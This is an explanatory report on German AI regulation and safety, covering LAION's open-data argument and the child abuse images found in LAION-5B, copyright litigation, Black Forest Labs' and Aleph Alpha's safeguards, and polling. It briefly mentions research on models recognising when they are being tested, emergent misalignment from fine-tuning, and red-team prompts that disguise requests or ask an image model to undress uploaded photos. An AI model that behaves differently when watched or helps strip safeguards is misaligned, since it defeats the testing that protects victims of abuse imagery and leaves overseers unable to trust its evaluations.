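In December 2025 the data protection authorities responded to the digital omnibus, the Commission's plan to change data protection law for AI. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), they welcomed the aim of greater legal certainty and agreed that the development and training of AI models needed their own rules. They had also cited legal certainty in 2023, when they argued against self-regulation.

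In its November 2023 statement, the German AI Association also complained that the Act overlapped with existing law on products such as medical devices. It had little success then, but by 2025 the Merz government was pressing a similar argument on behalf of manufacturers. One proposal was to move high-risk products to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which covers products such as cars and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products, so lawmakers have to write its requirements into each sector's law. On 11 March 2026 a group of organisations warned in an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), that the move would split up the rules and eventually cost companies more. In 2023, AI4People had predicted that self-regulation would create a similar patchwork. The May 2026 deal gave machinery a special arrangement, so the organisations lost at least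 part of this argument.

AlgorithmWatch kept its focus on present harm. In *Addition to the AI Act*, published in April 2026, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban on non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. They argued that such images overwhelmingly target women and deter them from taking part in public life, and they asked for careful wording so that the ban would not cover legitimate uses. The negotiators included a ban in the deal the following month.

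## LAION and the case for open-source AI

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a registered non-profit that gives away its datasets and models. Stable Diffusion, one of the image generators behind sexualised deepfakes, was trained on a LAION dataset that Hamburg schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann put together with a few volunteers. Schuhmann worked on it from a house on the edge of the city, according to The Japan Times (2023). LAION's co-founders include Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, who trained models on Jülich's JUWELS machine, according to Helmholtz (2023).

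Many people who worry about catastrophic risk want developers to withhold the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most capable models. LAION argues that AI is safer when anyone can download and examine it.

### How LAION-5B was built

The group's best-known dataset has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, 2.32 billion of them in English, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). It contains the images' web addresses but no images. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) and an interview by Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, describe how LAION made it:

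1. LAION took image addresses from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, along with the "alt text" that websites provide for people who cannot see a picture.
2. It downloaded the images and compared each with its text, using software based on CLIP, an OpenAI model. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the caption fits. If the text said "fruit" and the picture showed an ant, LAION dropped the pair.
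3. Other software estimated whether each image had a watermark or was sexually explicit. LAION also checked the images against a list of keywords to catch illegal material.
4. LAION published the addresses, captions and scores of the remaining pairs.

Anyone training a model on LAION-5B must download the images again. LAION's researchers used the dataset to reproduce CLIP and Stable Diffusion, and Google also used LAION's data to train Imagen.

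### The safety argument of 2023

In April 2023 LAION started a petition for a publicly funded international supercomputer for open-source AI, as The Decoder reported. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* sets out LAION's reasons more fully. If data, weights and code are public, researchers and authorities can audit a model, identify risks and develop countermeasures. A hospital or ministry can adapt an open model without sending private data to the company that made it. Small European firms can build on it too, which makes them less dependent on a few large ones.

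In a second letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), LAION called open source the "gold standard" for AI security and compared it to the Linux operating system, whose flaws a worldwide community finds and fixes.

The ELLIS network and the German AI Association supported the first letter. Its signatories included Bernhard Schölkopf and Antonio Krüger, who both later worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Robin Rombach, a co-developer of Stable Diffusion.

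Research in Tübingen supports part of the argument for open-source AI. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem could study how models recognise that they are being tested only because they had access to the models' internal activity, which companies with closed models rarely grant.

The Linux comparison is weaker. A programmer can read a faulty line of Linux and correct it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. A fix also helps only if people install it, and someone who makes abusive images, unlike someone who runs a web server, wants to keep the less safe version.

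In its letter, LAION also asked the EU to build public computing facilities where scientists could test the highest-risk systems in a "sandbox" with strong security controls. The request was sensible, but it implies that some systems are too dangerous to publish straight away, and LAION did not say in the letter who would decide when to release them.

### Child abuse images in the dataset

In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began to look for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, after an outsider had reported suspicious material and could not get anyone to act.

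Researchers cannot legally search for such images by looking at them, so Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Thiel could submit a web address and get a result without downloading anything. But the service's default limit was about five requests a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken roughly 37 years.

Thiel started with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit. PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first segment of one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel sent matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, and used those they confirmed to find others with similar CLIP numbers. This produced hundreds of thousands more images to check with PhotoDNA. A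 classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, identified likely abuse images that were not yet in any database.

Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The totals below come from 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* and from LAION (2024), which made its own count during the clean-up.

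| Count | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 (Thiel, 2023) | Suspected abuse images | Dead links and images Thiel did not check |
| 1,008 (Thiel, 2023) | Those that outside bodies confirmed | The same, and suspected images that nobody confirmed |
| 2,236 (LAION, 2024) | Links that matched lists from child-protection groups and Thiel | Altered copies, and images on none of the lists |

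LAION calls its figure an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. This goes too far, because LAION compared exact fingerprints, which no longer match if anything in the image changes. The comparison would miss a resized copy of a known picture. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found. Even 10,000 images, each showing the abuse of a child, would be fewer than two in every million.

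LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. In its statement, LAION (2023) also cited Hamburg's data protection commissioner as saying that European law required such data to be deleted immediately.

Anyone who compared the original dataset with a cleaned version could list the deleted links and use them as a directory of abuse images. LAION solved this by deleting far more links than it had to. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned release of 30 August 2024, comes in two versions. One leaves out about 65 million pairs and the other about 176 million, including most of the pornography. Even in the smaller set of deletions, only about one link in 29,000 is suspect. The new dataset has 5.53 billion pairs, and the deletions LAION describes account for only part of the reduction from the original.

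LAION also removed links to private photos of children that Human Rights Watch (2024) had found in the dataset. The photos showed 362 Australian and hundreds of Brazilian children.

Thiel and LAION agree that the audit was possible only because the data was public. Thiel told Hendrix that generative models with secret training data probably have the same problem to varying degrees. But LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before anyone published a count. People had noticed suspicious captions but had no legal way to investigate them, and the investigation required an institute with access to restricted databases.

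They disagree more about blame. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation before publication. It had relied partly on keywords such as "underaged", a legal term that is of little use with an image model. LAION now recommends that everyone who builds such datasets get lists of fingerprints from child-safety organisations, which more or less concedes Thiel's point. LAION also complained, fairly, that it had learned of the study from the press a day before publication. Security researchers normally warn the people responsible first.

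Thiel suggested that future datasets might leave out pictures of children altogether, but a study by Cretu and collaborators, described by CISPA, found that current detection methods are not accurate enough to do this thoroughly in large datasets.

### Models that nobody can recall

Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models trained on the data. In late 2023 there were probably thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, many adapted to produce explicit pictures. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

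Withdrawing the dataset did not affect these models. The start-up Runway ML removed an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from the platform Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Copies downloaded before then still work.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. If a separate program blocks explicit pictures, a user can delete that program. If the model has been trained to refuse certain requests, further training on a small set of examples can undo much of that training. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, as the attacks on Bing Chat showed, but the company running the model can fix it for everyone and block abusers' accounts.

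LAION's best evidence is about open data, while its critics' is about open weights. Stanford researchers could have audited LAION-5B even if nobody had released Stable Diffusion, although anyone with enough computing power could still have used the data to train a similar model. For small models, the benefits of open weights to research and competition will often outweigh the risk of misuse. That is much less likely for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a developer who discovers the danger after release cannot take the weights back. Vetted researchers could still examine such a model in a secure facility, much as LAION's letter proposed. This would not satisfy LAION's concern about concentrated power, because someone would still have to decide who gets access.

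### The open-source exemption

Neither the European Commission's draft of the AI Act nor the Council's version treated open-source AI as a separate category, according to Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023). LAION wrote to the Parliament asking it to exempt open models, "where appropriate", from rules intended for closed ones. The Parliament's text of June 2023 exempted open-source components but explicitly excluded foundation models, so LAION did not achieve its main aim at that stage.

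The final Act exempts open models from its two documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not charge for the model.

The exclusion of models with systemic risk hardly affects LAION. LAION trained its language model OpenLM-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on 1.25 trillion tokens. That took about 5 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of thumb, roughly 1/190 of the threshold for systemic risk. The exclusion matters more to companies that release the weights of much larger models.

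The Act also requires less openness than LAION does. LAION's letter included training data and code in its definition of an open-source release, and LAION has since criticised Meta and Mistral for publishing weights without them. Under the Act, a developer can qualify for the exemption while keeping its dataset private and publishing only a summary. The exemption therefore rewards developers for releasing weights, which is irreversible, without requiring them to release the kind of data that made the Stanford audit possible.

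LAION's influence on the exemption is hard to establish because no document traces the final wording to its letters. LAION was early and had well-known scientists behind it, but Open Future had raised the problem before LAION's first letter. GitHub, Creative Commons and others asked for more support for open source in July 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023), and the European AI Forum and Aleph Alpha proposed lighter duties for open models that October.

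LAION has continued to campaign alongside larger groups. In November 2025 it signed the Open Source Initiative's open letter *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* with Hugging Face, Wikimedia Deutschland and the German AI Association, among others.

### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued LAION over one picture. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of the picture from a photo agency's website to compare the image with its caption. The website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke wants an injunction against the copying.

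German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information. Section 44b is the German version of the EU rule that the German AI Association cited in 2023. Anyone can use it unless the rights holder has objected, and objections for online works must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out.

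| Court | General exception (44b) | Research exception (60d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, 27 September 2024 | Left open | Covers LAION |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 10 December 2025 | Covers LAION | Covers LAION |
| Federal Court of Justice, hearing on 3 September 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) notes that the first ruling concerned only the making of a dataset, not the training of a model. On appeal, the judges held that Kneschke had not shown that a notice in ordinary language was machine-readable in 2021. Language models can now easily interpret such a notice, so a photographer with a more recent case might do better.

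The judges also accepted that building a dataset is part of research, even if companies use the result. According to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), what mattered was that no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. 404 Media reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, funded the dataset's development, but funding a project does not in itself give a company control of the organisation.

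At the federal hearing, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so LAION needs a copyright exception. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, but LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining because it yields information about whether the picture and text match. The wording of the law favours LAION on this point, since Section 44b covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

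The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but this may not settle the case. The exceptions come from an EU directive, and Preiss reported after the hearing, in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026), that the judges were poised to refer the dispute to the EU's top court.

A victory for LAION would not necessarily protect the companies that use its data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Section 44b covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made in training the model, and a text that a model has memorised counts as a copy. An appeal is pending. If the higher courts agree, LAION could lawfully publish its list of links while a company that trained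 a model on the linked pictures broke the law.

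## Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and the duties of German model developers

Robin Rombach, who co-developed Stable Diffusion and signed LAION's first open letter, now runs Black Forest Labs, a Freiburg company that publishes the weights of some of its image models. Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that the government hoped to help in 2023, has stopped competing at the frontier and sells AI to public authorities and businesses. The two companies face different safety problems, because a ministry mainly needs Aleph Alpha's software to be reliable and to keep government files confidential, while someone running an image model on a home computer may want to make a fake nude picture of a classmate.

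### Aleph Alpha joins Cohere

Aleph Alpha once looked like a German rival to OpenAI. It has since stopped developing large language models and turned to specialised applications for businesses, according to a news report republished by Infinity Compliance. Part of that work is fine-tuning other companies' models, Bertuzzi reported in 2025. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, had to step down as chief executive only months before the Canadian developer Cohere took it over, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

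The companies announced their plan on 24 April 2026. The main backer is Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and was already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha (Fortune, 2026). Its companies committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the merger agreement on 16 September, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). The combined company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). In late October, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) put Schwarz Group's investment in the billions.

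Aleph Alpha's shareholders are to receive about 10% of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by Infinity Compliance. At the reported valuation, their stake would be worth about $2 billion. That is a good result for them, but it falls well short of the government's hope in 2023 for a German company that could compete at the frontier.

The companies call their product "sovereign AI", meaning that governments and regulated industries keep full control of their data. In its September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Such safeguards could protect a ministry from a foreign supplier that reads its files or cuts off its access. They do not help if the model gives wrong answers or follows an instruction hidden in an email, which would do the same damage wherever the server is located.

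Some of Aleph Alpha's technical work addresses reliability, and a robustness researcher would recognise it as safety work. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes HAL, an architecture that changes how a model splits text into tokens and makes the model better at handling unexpected input, such as an unfamiliar language. The company can also develop evaluation frameworks that check whether a model works as expected.

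Aleph Alpha explains its view of regulation in *A Signature and a Stance*, its statement on signing the EU's code of practice, which it helped to draft at the AI Office's invitation. As evidence of its good practice, the company lists model cards, detailed documentation and source-available code, which outsiders can read but not necessarily use freely. The statement does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control or weapons, which is unsurprising because Aleph Alpha no longer builds frontier models. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task, as research on emergent misalignment showed, so the company cannot rely entirely on the original developer's safety tests.

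The company also praises the code for "proportionality", by which it means that obligations grow with the size of the provider. This is fair for paperwork, but a provider's size is a poor guide to the danger its models pose, because a small company can release a model that many people use.

### An image company in Freiburg and San Francisco

Black Forest Labs started in August 2024 with $31 million from investors led by the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By October 2026 it had a team of 100, and its last funding round had valued it at $3.25 billion, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on its FLUX models.

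GTAI, Germany's trade promotion agency, lists Freiburg as Black Forest Labs' headquarters, but the legal position is less clear. The company's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which the AI Act requires, names Black Forest Labs Inc. of San Francisco as the provider of FLUX 3, Germany's best-known AI model, and the Freiburg company as its representative in the EU. Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026), developers in the EU contract with the Freiburg company. The Act's duties are the same whichever company is the provider.

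Black Forest Labs attracted controversy within two weeks of its launch, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began to offer image generation with very few safeguards. Users could make a fake picture of Donald Trump smoking marijuana and post it straight to X. *Meet Black Forest Labs* (2024) reported that the feature used the company's FLUX model. Musk's company chose how to deploy the model, so the blame is at least shared, but the episode showed that a developer's intentions matter little once a customer decides to do without filters.

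### From training data to takedown requests

In March 2025 Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse material, and gained access to its detection tools (Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025)). Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), published eleven months later, describes the company's safeguards, which concentrate on child abuse images and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

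Before training, the company removes known abuse images and several categories of nude and pornographic material. Removing the second group matters because a model trained on lawful images of naked adults and of children may be able to produce an abuse image even if its training data contained none.

The company then fine-tunes the model several times to suppress certain concepts, both in written requests and in requests to alter an uploaded photo. On its own servers, it also filters prompts, uploads and finished pictures. After release, it looks for abuse, bans users and asks websites to take down services that misuse its models. It reports to the Internet Watch Foundation and the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and gives the public an email address for safety concerns. It does not state how many reports it has received or how many sites have complied.

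Black Forest Labs attaches signed metadata to images from its online service, using the C2PA industry standard, so that people can recognise them as AI-generated. The code it publishes with its open-weight models includes an example of a watermark in the pixels. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) forbids users to remove such marks. However, a screenshot carries no metadata, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step. The marks help honest users and platforms that want to label content, but someone making a deepfake has good reason to avoid them.

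David Thiel said LAION should have checked for known abuse images using a child-safety organisation's lists. In this respect, Black Forest Labs has learned from the mistakes made with the data behind Stable Diffusion. But outsiders cannot check the result as Thiel did, because the training data is secret. The European Open Source AI Index found neither a list of data sources nor any training code for FLUX.2, a model family first released in November 2025. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* page lists both the quantity of data and the collection method as "undisclosed".

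According to the official summary for FLUX 3, which is slightly more detailed, the company used over a billion images and over a million hours of video, ran no web crawlers of its own, and got much of its data from third parties under confidential agreements. When asked to list large public datasets, the company answered "N/a". The form defines a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data for any one type of content, so the answer can be right only if the company used at least 34 public datasets each for text, images and video. The company names one public dataset as an example. On removing illegal content, it gives one general sentence and refers to its Responsible AI Development Policy.

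### What the outside tests measured

Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside testing company, to attack all five open-weight FLUX.2 models before their release. In about 3,800 prompts, the testers asked for illegal images directly, disguised their requests, or uploaded photos and asked the model to undress the people in them. Human reviewers classified the resulting images. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions so the developers could see whether their changes worked. It also ran the same evaluation on other companies' models.

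The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Safety fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98%.

These results are good evidence that a developer can make an open image model much harder to misuse, and that some competitors did not try very hard to do so. They don't show how often an attack on FLUX succeeds, because Black Forest Labs reported failure rates relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Black Forest Labs also paid for the evaluation and published the results itself.

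The absolute rate matters because an abuser can keep trying. Suppose that Hunyuan complied with 60% of attacks and a FLUX model with 6%. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts on FLUX succeeds would then be

1 − (1 − 0.06)^20 ≈ 0.71

if the attempts were independent. The smallest FLUX.2 models can produce a picture in under a second on suitable hardware, so 20 attempts might take less than a minute. If the true rate were 0.06%, the same 20 attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time.

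Black Forest Labs adds that ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. This applies to websites that run the model for customers, but not to private copies, because an abuser will not install a filter.

A larger gap, which the company acknowledges, is that the evaluation did not measure what happens when someone modifies the model, for example with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make such changes harder than with other models. It may be right, since the add-on has to supply more when the model was trained on little pornography. But the company offers no measurement, and it acknowledges that people upload LoRAs intended to produce sexual images of real people.

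### The most permissive licence

According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page, users must share their contact details and accept a non-commercial licence and an acceptable use policy to access FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter models also have a non-commercial licence, which requires users to apply filters or review images by hand. The two 4-billion-parameter models are under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no such conditions.

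Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the model card for one of the two, only "encourages" filters. It lists many forbidden uses, including child abuse images and harassment, but adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence. Although most of these uses are illegal anyway, the company cannot rely on the licence to stop them, whereas it can with its larger models.

The company made this choice because the small models, which it expected to spread most widely, had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests. Yet it recommends this base model for fine-tuning and LoRA training, the kind of change Cinder did not test. The model runs on a graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory and had 229,349 downloads in one month.

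Its successor needs even less memory. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces an open-weight model, released on 15 October 2026, and describes a version that runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory and supports LoRA training from the first day. The model has its own licence, the "FLUX Kommunity License".

### Signatures and systemic risk

The European Commission lists Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list specifies chapters only for xAI, which signed just the one on safety and security. Aleph Alpha had told the AI Office that it would leave that chapter out. Black Forest Labs confirms in its training summary that it signed a code with commitments on copyright, but does not say whether it also accepted the safety chapter.

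The safety chapter is meant for models with systemic risk. Other providers may sign it voluntarily if they specify which models it should cover, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to prove compliance on that subject, but this makes no difference if the duties don't apply to it.

Probably no German model falls under the systemic-risk duties. A provider has to notify the AI Office of any such model without delay, and neither company describes any of its models as posing systemic risk. The threshold of 10^25 operations covers only models at or near the frontier, such as GPT-4o, Grok 4 or Mistral's largest, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*.

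Black Forest Labs' training summary does not give the computing power used, so only a rough estimate is possible. A model with 32 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 52 trillion tokens, according to the rule of thumb for language models. If a one-megapixel picture counts as 4,000 tokens, that is 13 billion pictures, counting repeats. FLUX.2 [dev] seems unlikely to have trained on that many. FLUX 3 also trained on video, so there is less reason to think it stayed below the threshold.

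In the table, a dash marks a practice that Aleph Alpha does not mention in its statement on the code.

| | Aleph Alpha | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Model cards and documentation | Responsible AI Development Policy and usage policy |
| Outside testing | – | Cinder, before five open-weight releases |
| Incident reporting | – | Public email address, reports to two child-protection bodies |
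| General-purpose AI code | Signed, with the transparency and copyright chapters announced | Signed, chapters not listed |

Both companies also signed Section 1 of a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. The AI Act's marking obligations took effect on 2 August 2026.

### Whether a small developer needs a safety framework

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Most of these abilities concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that only generates images adds little to these dangers. Black Forest Labs had about four lawyers when its legal and policy heads, Adam Chen and Ben Brooks, spoke to its investor a16z in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*. Copying OpenAI's framework would take up much of the lawyers' time and protect hardly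 anyone.

Chen and Brooks accept rules that make developers disclose their risk assessments and test results. They object to rules that fix an acceptable level of risk, because a closed developer can meet the limit by adding filters to its service, while an open one has to build its safeguards into the model. Brooks also said that restricting access to general-purpose technology should be "a measure of last resort". He would first look for gaps in existing law, and pointed out that the United States had made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent only the year before.

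This argument is strong against licensing every model but weaker against limits on severe harms, because the difference between open and closed models that Brooks calls unfair is also a difference in risk. Regulators should not give a filter that people can remove as much weight as one they cannot.

The harm from image models is also easier to demonstrate than most of the harms that frontier frameworks address. By 2023 people had apparently used models like Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren, and none of those models came near the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act requires adversarial testing only for models above that threshold, so Black Forest Labs hired Cinder voluntarily, and a less careful competitor could release a similar model without such testing. The EU's new ban on apps that make sexualised deepfakes helps against companies that offer them, but much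 less against a teenager with a private copy of a model.

A small developer of image models therefore needs a narrow framework more than a frontier one. The developer should publish absolute failure rates, have testers repeat their attacks after modifying the model, and report how many complaints it receives and how it responds. Black Forest Labs already does part of this and says it favours disclosure. The company is worth $3.25 billion and can afford the extra testing.

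The case for exempting the company from broader safety work may also weaken as its products change. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes a model that learns from images, video and audio together, and the training summary also lists predicted actions among its outputs. Brooks expects such models to eventually control robots and operate computers. The company's usage policy currently forbids uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, as well as military and surveillance work. A model that acts in the physical world would need tests for many risks besides nudity, and the company would do well to develop them before it lifts those restrictions.

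## What Germans think about AI risk and how the media present it

Black Forest Labs voluntarily paid for outside tests of its image models, but few Germans would leave it to companies to control AI-made content. The polling company Forsa surveyed 1,002 people in May 2026 for Campact, a campaign organisation. In its report, *Einschätzungen zur Kontrolle und Regulierung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), 92% wanted stricter controls on large technology companies and penalties for those that leave AI-manipulated content online. Most Germans still see AI as more of an opportunity than a danger, and how worried they appear depends a good deal on the question.

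### Opportunity, danger and a world without AI

The digital association Bitkom commissioned telephone interviews with 1,003 people aged 16 or over between mid-February and mid-March 2026. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reports that 69% saw artificial intelligence more as an opportunity and 27% more as a danger. In the same interviews, 42% picked "I would rather live in a world without AI" as a statement that applied to them.

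Since 69% of the sample see AI mainly as an opportunity and 42% would prefer a world without it, at least 11% hold both views. The two can be consistent. A nurse, for example, may expect AI to shorten the paperwork and still miss the time before it. But a newspaper could truthfully report from the same interviews either that Germans welcome AI by more than two to one or that two in five would prefer a world without it. Even among people who use AI, 32% would rather live without it.

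The answers a survey offers matter too. In 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them more excited, more concerned, or equally concerned and excited. 53% of Germans chose the middle answer. Bitkom offered no middle answer, and only about 4% of its respondents did not pick a side. The table gives percentages from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The last two columns show how many people had "a lot of" or "some" trust in their own country and in the EU to regulate AI effectively.

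| Country | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | Trust own country | Trust EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17 | 29 | 53 | 70 | 71 |
| Netherlands | 16 | 34 | 48 | 68 | 68 |
| France | 15 | 35 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Britain | 13 | 39 | 46 | 57 | 56 |
| Italy | 12 | 50 | 37 | 37 | 42 |
| United States | 10 | 50 | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| South Korea | 22 | 16 | 61 | 55 | 53 |

Of the ten European countries in the survey, Germany had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI and the largest share who trusted their own country to regulate it.

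### Whether Germans trust the state to regulate AI

A Forsa survey for the TÜV association, which represents technical inspection companies, found almost the opposite. Forsa asked 1,001 people how much they trusted government policies in Germany and Europe to limit the possible negative effects of AI. *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, published by The Decoder, reports that 45% had little trust and 23% had none.

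The dates explain some of the difference. BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V* lists an article on consumers' low trust in AI policy dated 27 December 2024, a few weeks after Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed. Pew interviewed people in Germany the following spring. The questions also differ. Pew asked about Germany alongside the United States and China, which 33% and 23% of Germans trusted to regulate AI. Someone can think Germany would do better than either country and still doubt that its policies will prevent much harm.

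*Little Trust in the State when it Comes to AI Regulation*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, also found low trust in politicians on this subject after ChatGPT appeared. A minister who quotes only Pew's 70% is therefore choosing the most favourable figure. None of these answers can be a considered opinion of the AI Act, since nearly three quarters of the people in the TÜV survey had never heard of it.

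### Support for rules, and for a pause

Large majorities of Germans have favoured regulating AI for years. Before the AI Act passed, 83% supported it, according to TÜV-Verband's *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI*. More recent surveys asked about specific measures. The figures below come from the Campact survey, a Bitkom press release, epd's *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Umfrage*.

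| Client and pollster | Date | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | 2025 | 1,005 | Should the new government loosen AI regulation so that Germany becomes more competitive? | 56% yes |
| Campact, Forsa | 5–6 May 2026 | 1,002 | Should large technology companies face more control and punishment if they do not delete AI-manipulated content? | 92% yes, 7% no |
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier*, YouGov | 11–14 September 2026 | 2,161 eligible voters | Should development of especially powerful AI pause if experts seriously doubt that the risks can be controlled? | 64% yes, 20% no, 17% don't know |
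| *Internationale Politik*, Forsa | 9 and 12 October 2026 | 1,000 | How important are worldwide rules for the use of AI? | 70% very important, 19% important, 9% not important |

The first three questions give respondents a reason to agree. Few people would defend companies that leave fakes online, and few would object to competitiveness. Someone who wants lighter paperwork for a machine builder and strict limits on the most powerful models could consistently say yes to everything in the table. Friedrich Merz's government and its critics can therefore both claim public support.

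The organisations that commissioned the surveys also have a stake in AI regulation. TÜV companies earn money from inspections, Bitkom's members have to comply with the rules, and Campact campaigns for stricter ones. This is a reason to read the wording carefully, but the results still have value. Bitkom, for example, also reported that 42% would prefer a world without AI, which is poor publicity for its members.

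Support for a conditional pause varied little by party, from 61% among supporters of the far-right AfD to 72% among Green supporters. Opinion differed much more on worldwide rules, which 26% of AfD voters thought unimportant, compared with 1 to 4% of voters for the other parties the newspaper lists. AfD supporters back a pause almost as often as Christian Democrats do, so they may object more to the word "worldwide" than to strict rules.

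The 64% majority for a pause is only limited evidence of support for PauseAI, because the question supposed that experts already had serious doubts. PauseAI makes the stronger demand that developers bear the burden of proof. Agreeing by telephone or online also takes less effort than attending a rally, and about 90 people came to PauseAI's rally at the Brandenburg Gate seven weeks after the survey.

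### Extinction and the off switch

In November 2026, 92% of Germans wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems and nearly half feared that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026). A majority still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk.

"Could" covers everything from a remote possibility to a likely outcome, so the second figure does not show how likely people think extinction is. The demand for a switch is clearer, but nobody could meet it for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

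Bitkom's spring survey gives a better idea of how this fear ranks among others. Respondents could name several worries, and the association's presentation *Künstliche Intelligenz* lists the results:

- 50% worried about false information that is hard to recognise, and 50% about too few rules and controls
- 49% worried that AI would get too much power
- 43% worried about the security of their personal data
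- 18% worried that AI would discriminate against people
- 11% had no worries

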